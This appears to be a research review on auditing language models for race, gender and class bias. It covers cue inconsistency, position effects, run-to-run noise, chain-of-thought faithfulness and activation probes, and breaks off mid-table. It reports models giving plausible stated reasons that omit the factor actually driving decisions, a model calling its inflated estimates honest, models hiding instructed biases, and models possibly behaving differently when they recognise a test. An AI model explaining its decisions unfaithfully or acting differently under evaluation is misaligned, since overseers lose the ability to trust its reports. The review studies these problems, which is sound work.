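Researchers who change only names usually present their results as findings about race or gender, assuming that a dialect, a chat history or an explicit label would have given much the same answer. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, answered Americans' questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether something that had happened to them was illegal. The right answers did not depend on the user's race or gender.

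The prompts signalled race and gender through first names, labels such as "Black male", or earlier conversations with real users from the group. For race, the researchers also rewrote the questions in African American Vernacular English. For each question, they measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated the shifts between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same way. The results for race were as follows.

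| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, two collections of chat histories | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, chat histories and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

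Responses for two races signalled by the same kind of cue were more alike than responses for one race signalled by different kinds of cue. This contrast is probably a little exaggerated, because prompts with names had the same extra line for both races, and adding any line can change an answer. Each question also had 100 names per race from each list but only one dialect version, so random variation would lower the dialect correlations more than the others.

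The race gaps themselves are firmer evidence. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave race gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true in eight for gender. Tonneau and colleagues also compared single cues with the direction most cues agreed on, and found that a single cue pointed the other way in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may be wrong, and many of the gaps were tiny, especially for names, but a researcher using only one cue could not have noticed the disagreement.

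One reason audits of the same model disagree is that models recognise some cues far more easily than others. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from labels, 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list, 9.7% from dialect, and less than 2% from chat histories. Cues also change more than the user's apparent identity. Chat histories raised the reading level of the prompts and dialect lowered it, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models. A model can therefore treat a group differently because of how its members write, even if it doesn't identify the group.

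Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues across seven models. They tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic. Names in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, produced significant differences in one combination, real chat histories in nine, and explicit statements by the user in 20. The answers under different cues still correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These correlations do not necessarily show more agreement than Tonneau and colleagues found, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts, and answers vary mostly because the questions differ.

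### Class has no agreed cue

The problem is worse for class than for race and gender, which have standard labels that people choose for themselves on official forms. A researcher who tests for class may mean income, education, occupation or an old family name, and these can shift results in different directions. In the American admissions audit, a fee waiver improved poorer applicants' chances while a poorer ZIP code slightly reduced them. If one tester changes the surname Tranter to Fairfax-Lyle and another changes the father from a warehouse operative to a surgeon, they could get different results without either making a mistake, because the first has measured the effect of a surname and the second the effect of a parent's job. A tester would need similar results from several cues before calling either one "the effect of class".

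Writing style is another possible cue, and is hard to remove from a personal statement. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), two models rewrote 1,000 complaints about American financial firms in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Complaints in college-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous remedies, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point.

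GPT-4o-mini attributed 92% of the rewritten complaints to college-educated people, yet its decisions still varied with the educational style. Asking a model what it infers is useful for checking surnames, but it would have missed the effect here, as with OLMo 2.

### The order of the candidates

Audits that show a model two candidates together can disagree because the order of the candidates can affect its choice. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage, and swapped the gender labels so that neither sex had better documents. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time and the first person listed 57.2% of the time. A tester who always listed the candidate named Fairfax-Lyle first could mistake an order effect of this size for a class gap of 14 points. For unwelcome outcomes, such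 as a layoff or an eviction, order had little or no effect.

Coming first can put a résumé at a disadvantage. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. Because the effect of order varies, testers can't apply a standard correction for it.

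Showing every pair in both orders removes the order effect from the average, but it can't recover the information lost when a model chooses by position in most pairs, because a class cue can then change few of its decisions.

### Scores, rankings and forced choices

The answer format can also change whether an audit finds an advantage or a penalty for a group. Lukk gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names, and those with Asian names scored 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names came 0.067 places lower than those with White names, while those with Black names did about as well as those with White names.

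Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five models and 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, models rated Black names 0.047 points higher, about half of Lukk's figure. In rankings, Black and White names differed by 0.008 places, and after collecting more data they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 places. This is good evidence against a sizeable ranking penalty for Black names in hiring, but Lukk's clearest penalty was for Asian names. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed tied ranks, so a reversal could still appear when models have to rank everyone without ties.

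One audit checked the sensitivity of its test by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The analysis recovered 0.48 of an added gap of 0.50, but it could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Few audits include this check, and without it a reader can't tell whether a null result comes from a fair model or a weak test.

Forcing a model to choose between résumés can produce a large gap between groups even when the model rates them almost equally. When Chen and Xiao forced a choice in their Sydney study, the ratio of selection rates between minority and Anglo versions was 0.39. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the time. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious because the forced choices depended largely on position and other features of the format. The gap may still matter to some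 employers, though. A firm with one interview slot has to break ties, and a model that always breaks them in the same direction will disadvantage someone, so the best test uses the same format as the employer.

Yes-or-no answers can hide an effect. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted both versions every time. A surname that lowered the score by 12 points would not have changed its shortlisting decisions either.

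### The wording of the prompt

Adding details about the employer greatly widened racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, but simple rewording may matter less. Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased their instructions in two ways, and the new wording appeared to cut Black applicants' ratings by as much as 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. This happened because the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to about 0.01 points. Matched pairs are meant to prevent this error, so testers should check that the groups still match in every subset they analyse.

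*Compared to What?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, comparing the effect of a chosen change to a prompt with that of a neutral paraphrase that alters about as many words. In 120 tests on medical questions, only five effects stood out from the paraphrases, and all five came from adding expressive language such as exclamations. This baseline shows whether a change affects the answers more than ordinary rewording does. It is less useful for deciding whether a change is unfair, because a surname could move decisions no more than a paraphrase does and still move them in the same direction every time.

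### Random variation between runs

The noise floor, the rate at which identical runs give different decisions, also varies by decision and by model. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical AI system ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Two identical runs gave different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

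An obvious way to use the floor is to ask whether changing a surname produces more disagreement than rerunning the same record. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a weak test. Suppose a model advances a record with probability p under one surname and q under the other. The chance that two runs with different surnames disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

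The first term on the right is the average disagreement between identical runs, and changing the surname adds only the square of its effect. If a record advances 60% of the time as Fairfax-Lyle and 50% as Tranter, identical runs disagree 49% of the time on average, and runs with different surnames disagree 50% of the time. An auditor could easily dismiss that one-point difference as noise, even though the record advances ten percentage points more often as Fairfax-Lyle.

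Fairfax-Lyle alone advances in 30% of pairs and Tranter alone in 20%, so the disagreements favour Fairfax-Lyle. McNemar's test uses this difference and works with a single run of each version.

Testers can reduce the noise but may not be able to remove it. Setting the temperature to zero stopped the disagreements in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines, but a model hosted by an outside company still varied. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main model's noise. The audit should use the employer's settings, because an employer that doesn't take majorities would get noisier decisions than an audit that does.

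### Test records written by models

Many testers have a language model write or rewrite their records, which can introduce differences that have nothing to do with the cue. In Priest, two models rewrote the complaints, and one of the three systems tested gave probabilities for each remedy, which made it possible to break down the variation in its answers across versions of the same complaint. About 47% of that variation came from which model had done the rewriting, while effects of the intended style that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6%. The difference between rewriting models largely cancels out when a tester compares two styles written by the same model, but it could outweigh the effect of style when a tester compares one model's rewrites with another's, or rewrites with originals.

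The rewriting models had instructions to preserve every fact, but they didn't always do so. Two other models checked a sample for changes that could reasonably affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of rewrites and the other 11.7%, and they often disagreed about which rewrites to flag, so the true rate is uncertain. The flagged changes don't seem to explain the unstable decisions. Among rewrites that passed the check, GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money still differed between styles 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% before.

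Models that judge applications can also favor those written by certain models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports this preference regardless of the candidate's quality. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) isolates the effect by showing a model two summaries of the same résumé, one of which it wrote. For most class cues, auditors can avoid this problem by writing the record once and using ordinary software to replace the surname or the father's job.

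### Do models recognise a bias test?

A matched pair shown side by side looks artificial, since real applicants rarely submit identical applications under different names. A model that recognised the test might behave better than usual. Lukk's results fit this explanation. The models divided $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in a name that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of the rise may be chance, because the averages ignore which group received more and unequal splits leave more room for random gaps.

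A fair judge would also treat identical requests equally, whether or not it recognised a test. Vohra and Ravikiran added a control in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied these candidates 100% of the time, as they did when only race differed. The ties therefore weren't specific to race and can't show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

Recognition is also hard to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models labelled 70% of the disguised racial comparisons as fairness tests, but also 74% of similar prompts with no racial comparison. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they called 89% of the obvious tests fairness or bias tests, 2% of the disguised ones and none of the prompts with a single application. The last result is reassuring for audits that show one record at a time,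 though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

There is better evidence that cues about testing can change behaviour. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models which pronoun fits a person with a given physical attribute. Mentioning gender, or phrasing the prompt as an instruction, shifted the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" by about half the possible maximum on average, usually towards "they". The models may have learned to give neutral answers to such prompts without detecting that they were being tested.

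*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in a task about donations, although that bias concerned the models' own values, not groups of people. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models wrote that they were being tested but behaved much as before. A direct test for class bias would be to add an evaluation notice to a random half of the surname pairs and compare the gap with and without it.

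### Design rules and their costs

Audits should use several cues for each characteristic, although testing the surname, the school, the father's job and the writing style takes four times as many runs as testing the surname alone. The runs are cheap (about $7 for the whole Chilean surname study), but preparing the cues costs more because each one needs its own evidence of what it signals. The cues may also give different results, in which case the tester won't have a single figure for class.

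A within-group control helps separate the effect of a group from the quirks of one name. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency care, changed names within the same race and gender, such as Keisha to Aaliyah. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group for a similar reason. A class audit would replace Fairfax-Lyle with another upper-class surname. If that changes the scores as much as switching to Tranter does, class is probably not the reason. This control is separate from the rare-surname control, which tests for unfamiliarity. Adding the within-group control increases the number of runs by half and uses up more of the few surnames with good evidence about class.

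Testers can estimate the noise by running everything twice, but this doubles the cost. Estimating the effect on an individual applicant may take ten or more runs per version. A tester who needs only the average effect can save money by repeating just a random sample of the records.

Making prompts more realistic by disguising the comparison among varied applications makes the results less precise. With 150 disguised sets of four hiring applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect only ranking differences of about 0.25 places or more. They needed another 600 sets to bring this down to 0.07. Realistic cues also carry other information, as the dialect prompts did, so researchers may need a second, more artificial test to explain an effect.

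Before seeing the results, the tester has to decide how large an effect would matter (the margin) and defend that choice. A stricter margin requires more pairs. If 6% of pairs are discordant and the surname has no effect, a tester needs about 1,300 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within two percentage points, and about 5,100 for the same chance of showing that it is within one.

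## What the model's stated reasons reveal

Matched pairs take money and planning, so an employer may prefer the simpler check of asking the model to explain each decision and looking for explanations that mention the applicant's family. Most current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The check would work if models reliably wrote down whatever changed their decisions.

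An early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), recounted in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), gave reason to doubt models' stated reasons. They reordered material in the prompt to favour a particular answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that answer but never mentioned the reordering in their explanations, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

### Repeating a cue and citing it

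A model verbalises a factor when its reasoning presents that factor as a reason for the decision. For example, "Millbrook pupils tend to need extra support, which counts against this application" verbalises the school, while "Attended Millbrook Community School" only repeats the record. A keyword search for "Millbrook" would find both, so a person or another model has to read them to tell the difference.

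Dismissals, such as a statement that the father's job is irrelevant, are harder to classify. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as verbalising the factor, but treats similar remarks elsewhere in the study as false alarms. The classification matters because a model could dismiss the father's job and still mark the applicant down for it. In the urn game that Arnold and colleagues ran, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that a Black professor's race, gender and job had no effect on how far it trusted the report, and answered 50%. It gave the same justification with answers as high as 100%, so we can learn little from it about how the model reached its number.

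### An automated search for uncited factors

Most audits test factors that the researchers already suspect. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of factors as well as the testing.

1. They sort the records into ten groups and take three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 records, without seeing the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might sway a biased judge.
2. Another model writes two versions of each record, one with the factor and one without. A third model checks a sample of these pairs, and the factor survives only if at least 75% of them change little else.
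3. They drop any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its answers to the original records.
4. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with 200 records and adding more in stages. McNemar's test shows whether the discordant pairs lean in one direction. To allow for the number of tests, the researchers divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors, so with 50 factors a result needs a p-value below 0.001.
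5. They also drop any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs. Whatever remains is an unverbalised bias.

Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, chose whom to interview for a technology job, which loans to approve and which students to admit. The method found 52 unverbalised biases, though many are the same factor in different wording. Effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. In the six models other than Grok, every gender result favoured women and every race result favoured minority applicants.

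Arcuschin and colleagues call these effects lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline results. The tests do miss many real biases. The researchers estimate that an effect usually had to be 4 to 5 points to have an 80% chance of detection. But a smaller effect is more likely to pass when chance has inflated it, so the reported sizes may be too high.

### One debt ratio, two verdicts

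Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the approval. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

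Another pair of applications relates more closely to class. A janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude rejected the loan, writing that the figure was far too high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. Someone who read only the rejection would see Claude openly using the applicant's occupation to judge his honesty, and would have no sign that race affected the decision.

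A single pair like this can mislead, though. The models answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions would have flipped even between identical copies. When chance flips a decision, there is no hidden factor to cite. This affects the 30% threshold too. Suppose 10% of pairs are discordant and the factor moves approvals by 3.4 points, all in one direction. The factor then accounts for about 34% of the discordant pairs and chance for the rest, so a model that cited the factor every time it changed a decision would still cite it in only 34% of them, barely above the threshold. If 20% of pairs were discordant, the figure would be 17%, and the search would wrongly classify the model as having an unstated bias.

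Some of the results are too lopsided for this explanation. The janitor's pair comes from a test in which ethnicity moved Claude's approvals by 6.0 points. Across the study, the two members of a pair got different decisions in 5% to 20% of pairs, so a 6.0-point effect amounts to at least 30% of those split pairs. A candid model would have cited ethnicity at least that often in them, but Claude cited it in only 1.7%.

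### What the search found about family background

None of the 52 biases involves parents or schools. The closest are two features of writing, which may reflect education and upbringing. Arcuschin and colleagues found both in loan decisions, then tested them on one model in each of the other tasks.

| Factor | Loans | Hiring | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | +2.1 to +4.8 points in three models, mostly uncited | +21.5 points, cited in 79% of responses | Cited too often to test |
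| Formal writing | +3.3 and +4.4 points in two models, mostly uncited | No clear effect | Cited too often to test |
| School prestige | No result | Dropped because the degree changed too | No result |
| Parents' education or jobs | No result | No result | No result |

Neither writing factor signals family background alone. Grammatical errors may suggest a recent immigrant, a poor education or a careless applicant. In one formal-tone pair, the casual applicant wanted money to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wanted a holiday with family, so Gemma 3 27B may have responded to the mention of family as well as the tone.

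The search did not test school prestige in hiring because only 55% of the pairs passed the quality check. When the software replaced an elite university with a community college, it often also replaced a bachelor's degree with a two-year one.

The admissions results show why the empty cells are weak evidence that models ignore family background. The search dropped 78% to 87% of the candidate factors before measuring any effect, because the tested models cited them so often. Grok's reasoning listed "first-gen" status among the advantages an applicant lacked, and credited another applicant with adding diversity through "SES", or socioeconomic status. The models in the earlier admissions audit also cited hardship as a reason to admit someone. A search for uncited factors misses such a preference however large it is, so an auditor interested in class would have to test the cited factors too.

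### Identical résumés with opposite explanations

In one setting of their hiring experiment, Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They read the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, and none of it mentioned race or gender. With only 63 cases, the true rate of such mentions could be as high as about 5%, but a recruiter reading these explanations would have learned almost nothing about the bias.

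In the published example, the same résumé appears once under the name Tamika Williams and once under Todd Baker. In both explanations, the model cited the engineering degree and roughly twenty years of experience as strengths, and the military background and the résumé's format as concerns. It decided that Williams's skills would transfer and recommended an interview, but that the same concerns kept Baker out of the top group. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and only comparing them shows that something other than the stated reasons may have changed the decision.

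Karvonen and Marks also searched the explanations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for keywords, and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender either, but the prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which left little room to mention them.

The models may not have been hiding anything when they left race out of their stated reasons. A model may be unable to report what influenced its decision, just as a recruiter may sincerely believe that a name made no difference. The anti-bias instructions in the prompts may also have discouraged any mention of race. Training could contribute too, since *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models favour unfaithful explanations when their training scores the whole written reasoning. We cannot infer from this how often models would mention class,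 which carries less legal risk and which they discuss freely in admissions.

Models can hide a factor when told to, but matched pairs can still expose it. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and leave the reason out of its explanations. Their matched-pair search detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, and it correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly.

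### Who decides what counts as a reason?

In all 6 missed cases, the model used to judge the explanations wrongly marked the secret factor as cited. Reading explanations at this scale requires such a judge, and Arcuschin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. On 100 examples, it agreed 84% of the time with the consensus of two human readers, who were also authors of the study. In most of its errors, it marked a factor as cited when the readers found no citation, which would make the search miss biases. For socioeconomic factors such as first-generation status, the judge models they compared tended to make the opposite error and overlook real citations. An audit for class bias could therefore report a bias as hidden when the audited model had plainly stated its reason.

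The exact threshold matters less because most factors were cited either nearly always or hardly ever. Only 8% of the factors with discordant pairs had citation rates between 20% and 40%.

Judges can also miss a reason that the model states indirectly. A model that marks Tranter down for "limited exposure to professional environments" may be reacting to the father's warehouse job or to the lack of an internship. Changing only the father's job would show which.

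### Do newer reasoning models disclose more?

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, seem more likely than other models to acknowledge some planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that the experiment covered only hints that encourage a model to agree with someone. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models acknowledged hints less than 20% of the time.

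An applicant's surname is a different kind of cue from a professor's suggestion, so Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their search found three unverbalised biases in each model's loan decisions. For each model, it excluded 97% of the factors that significantly affected decisions because the model cited them. The two models appeared equally open about their reasons, but the comparison could miss a modest advantage for the reasoning model, because many of the cited factors were probably ordinary lending criteria and each model had only three unverbalised biases.

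Planted hints are also becoming less useful as a test, because recent models often ignore them. *Value Leakage* instead examines whether models disclose the influence of their own values. In one task, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly calling its figures honest. When the donation depended on a high estimate instead, a Qwen model wrote that it should aim for a number high enough to trigger it. Openness about this influence therefore varies a good deal between developers' models. An employer may also not see the full reasoning, since many commercial models show only a summary.

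The most relevant recent test for family background compares stated cues with ones that a model has to infer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on contested subjects, along with evidence of the user's views. Some prompts summarised those views, while others contained raw material such as e-mails or browsing history. The researchers counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

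All 15 models stated that decision less often when they had to infer the user's views. The inferred cues were slightly harder to read, but a gap of 13 to 14 points remained after the researchers accounted for this. The models also stated it less often when the material came from a software tool instead of the user's message, which is how an automated recruiter would often receive a CV. Most cues to family background must be inferred, since an application is far more likely to contain a postcode than the words "from a poor family". The result may not fully apply to judgements about applicants, because a model has an obvious reason to please its user but not an applicant.

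Asking models to explain how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in disclosure between tool and user material in seven models, but in four of them mainly because they became less open about the user's message. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's two open models and made no clear difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro. There is little sign that the effects have gone away, even in the newest models. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found small average advantages for women and Black applicants across 18 models, but did not collect any reasoning.

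Gema and colleagues also measured how much a model's reasoning helps in detecting the influence of a cue. They had GPT-5.6 Luna score how far each answer had been tailored, with and without the reasoning. With the reasoning, its accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning improved accuracy by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

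## Probes that read inferred background from internal states

A cue that changes a model's decision has to pass through the model's activations, so researchers can look for traces of it there even if the model's written reasons leave it out. If a model has inferred that an applicant called Tranter is working class, the inference might show up in its activations even if its output never mentions class. Most commercial developers don't let outsiders see activations, so nearly all of this research uses open models, many of them small.

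### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers the class that a surname suggests.

1. The researcher runs a few thousand records through the model and saves the activations from one layer at one point in each text, usually the last word. Each record becomes a long list of numbers, h.
2. They label each record with the background that its surname suggests.
3. They fit a classifier to the lists and labels. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results (written w·h), adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability:

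   P(well-off family) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

4. They test the classifier on records that it didn't see in training, then repeat the process for the other layers.

*It's How You Ask* (2026), a typical example, studied gendered language using 2,068 texts and a small Llama model whose layers each produce 3,072 numbers. The probe told two gender-associated writing styles apart 98.8% of the time at the best layer, but identified the gender of the name at the end of a message only 71.7% of the time.

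A high score directly shows only that a simple calculation can recover the characteristic from the activations. Researchers often take it to mean that the model represents the characteristic, which is a stronger claim. Because the surname is in the text, a probe could distinguish "Fairfax-Lyle" from "Tranter" even if the activations preserved only the spelling.

### A dashboard of the inferred user

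In 2024, Chen and colleagues built the best-known probes for class, which read a user's socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open Meta model. They built similar probes for age, gender and education. To get labelled conversations, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with specified attributes. They then built a prototype chatbot with a dashboard that showed users what the model had inferred about them and let them correct it.

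The researchers trained two kinds of probe. Reading probes used activations recorded after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, and reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Control probes, designed for changing the model's behaviour, used activations from the end of the user's own message and reached 0.91 to 0.96.

These scores may not show that the model inferred the user's background, because the wording of the conversations could also produce them. A model playing a poor user tends to write stereotypical text, which might mention overdue bills or cheap meals, and simple software could detect those words without access to the model's internal states.

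### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this in October 2026 by comparing the probes with a text floor, the accuracy that a classifier can reach from surface wording alone. The classifier used only words, pairs of words and short strings of letters from the conversations. Garg also defines a ceiling, the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input, and a normalised score:

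U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A U of 0 means the probe predicts no better than the wording alone does, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything the wording misses. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for these conversations and so set it to 1, which can only make a positive U smaller.

| Attribute | Guessing | Text floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.11 |
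| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.14 |

For socioeconomic status, the probe was right 97% of the time, and a text classifier using only the wording was right 96% of the time. Every reading probe scored within the interval for its text floor (the text classifier's score), and every control probe scored below its floor. A probe can do worse than the text classifier because it uses one list of numbers from one point in the text, while the classifier uses every word.

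The values of U mean little here because even rounding changes U a lot when the floor leaves only four points of room. For socioeconomic status, the rounded figures would give 0.01/0.04, or 0.25, instead of the published 0.14.

Garg also found that the user's messages alone gave floors of 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues weren't coming from the assistant's replies. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, the floor for socioeconomic status fell from 0.96 to 0.90, which means the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a poor person.

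Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model builds a picture of its user. The conversations include the attribute in their text by design, so a model with an excellent picture of its user and a model with none could produce the same scores. Testing for such a picture requires texts whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Earlier probes, which used Llama-2's activations to predict where in the world a named place is, did better in the same comparison. The letters in the names explained 61% of the variation, while the probes explained 88% for a small model and 91% for a large one, for U values of 0.70 and 0.77. For places within New York City, however, the letters explained 33%, and the probes explained 22% for the small model and 36% for the large one. Borough names and street numbers could account for all of these New York results. A probe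 for rich and poor postcodes would face the same difficulty, because neighbouring postcodes begin with the same characters.

### Other ways a probe can mislead

Even a linear classifier can memorise its training data. The gendered-language probe had 3,072 weights and about 1,650 training texts in each round, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even when they are random. Testing on new records helps only if the surnames are also new, because the probe may otherwise recognise a surname such as Fairfax-Lyle from training. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats a standard recommendation to add control tasks. In a control task for surnames, the researcher would assign each surname to a class at random and retrain the probe. If the probe still scored well on new records with the same surnames,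 memorisation could explain the original result.

Another check measures how quickly a classifier learns. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on growing portions of their data and added up the errors each one made on the next portion. The total is small when a characteristic is easy to read from the activations, because the classifier then needs only a few examples. For gender and age, this check and ordinary probes gave similar results. Results varied widely with the type of text. With one model, the F1 score for the writer's gender was 81% on Facebook posts by public figures and 57% on those by members of Congress.

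A probe can also detect a topic instead of the attribute it is labelled with. If the poor users in the training data always ask about budget recipes, a probe labelled "socioeconomic status" may detect budget recipes. Real users give fewer such hints, and the probes in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) performed poorly on real conversations.

The prompt may cause the inference that the probe then finds. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, used linear models to estimate economic statistics from activations. For regions, the estimates were better when the prompt began a sentence about the statistic than when it only named the place. The dashboard's reading probes used activations taken after a prompt about the user, so they may show what the model can infer when asked. A recruiter's prompt doesn't ask about class, so an audit should take activations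 from a similar prompt.

It also matters whether the labels describe a person's actual background or what the model assumes about it. If a solicitor's daughter attends Millbrook and a model takes her for working-class, the model is wrong about her but has still made the inference that the audit is meant to detect. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, therefore also compare their readings with the model's "revealed belief", meaning the assumptions about the user that show in its answers. For example, a model that tells someone to renew their driving licence in Tokyo has assumed that they live in Japan. On real conversations, their method matched users' stated gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

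Even a valid probe shows only that the model could use the information it finds. To learn whether the model does use it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's decisions change.

### Probes for income, neighbourhood and caste

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided much of the wording problem by training probes on one kind of cue and testing them on another. The training texts were short introductions in which users either described themselves with a phrase such as "from a low income family" or gave no personal details. The probes' possible outputs were high status, low status and "no information".

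In the test conversations, users never mentioned their income. They asked for advice six times, either on neutral topics or on foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that stereotypes associate with rich or poor people. In one low-status template, the user complained that friends joked about them being lazy. These messages share little wording with the introductions, so a text classifier trained on the introductions would have had almost no familiar wording to use.

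The researchers also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a word a lower probability. They added "I think the socio-economic status of this user is" and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "high" or "low" as the next word. The table shows how often each method gave the stereotyped answer at the end of neutral and stereotyped conversations.

| Model | Probe: high | Probe: low | Surprisal: high | Surprisal: low |
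|---|---|---|---|---|
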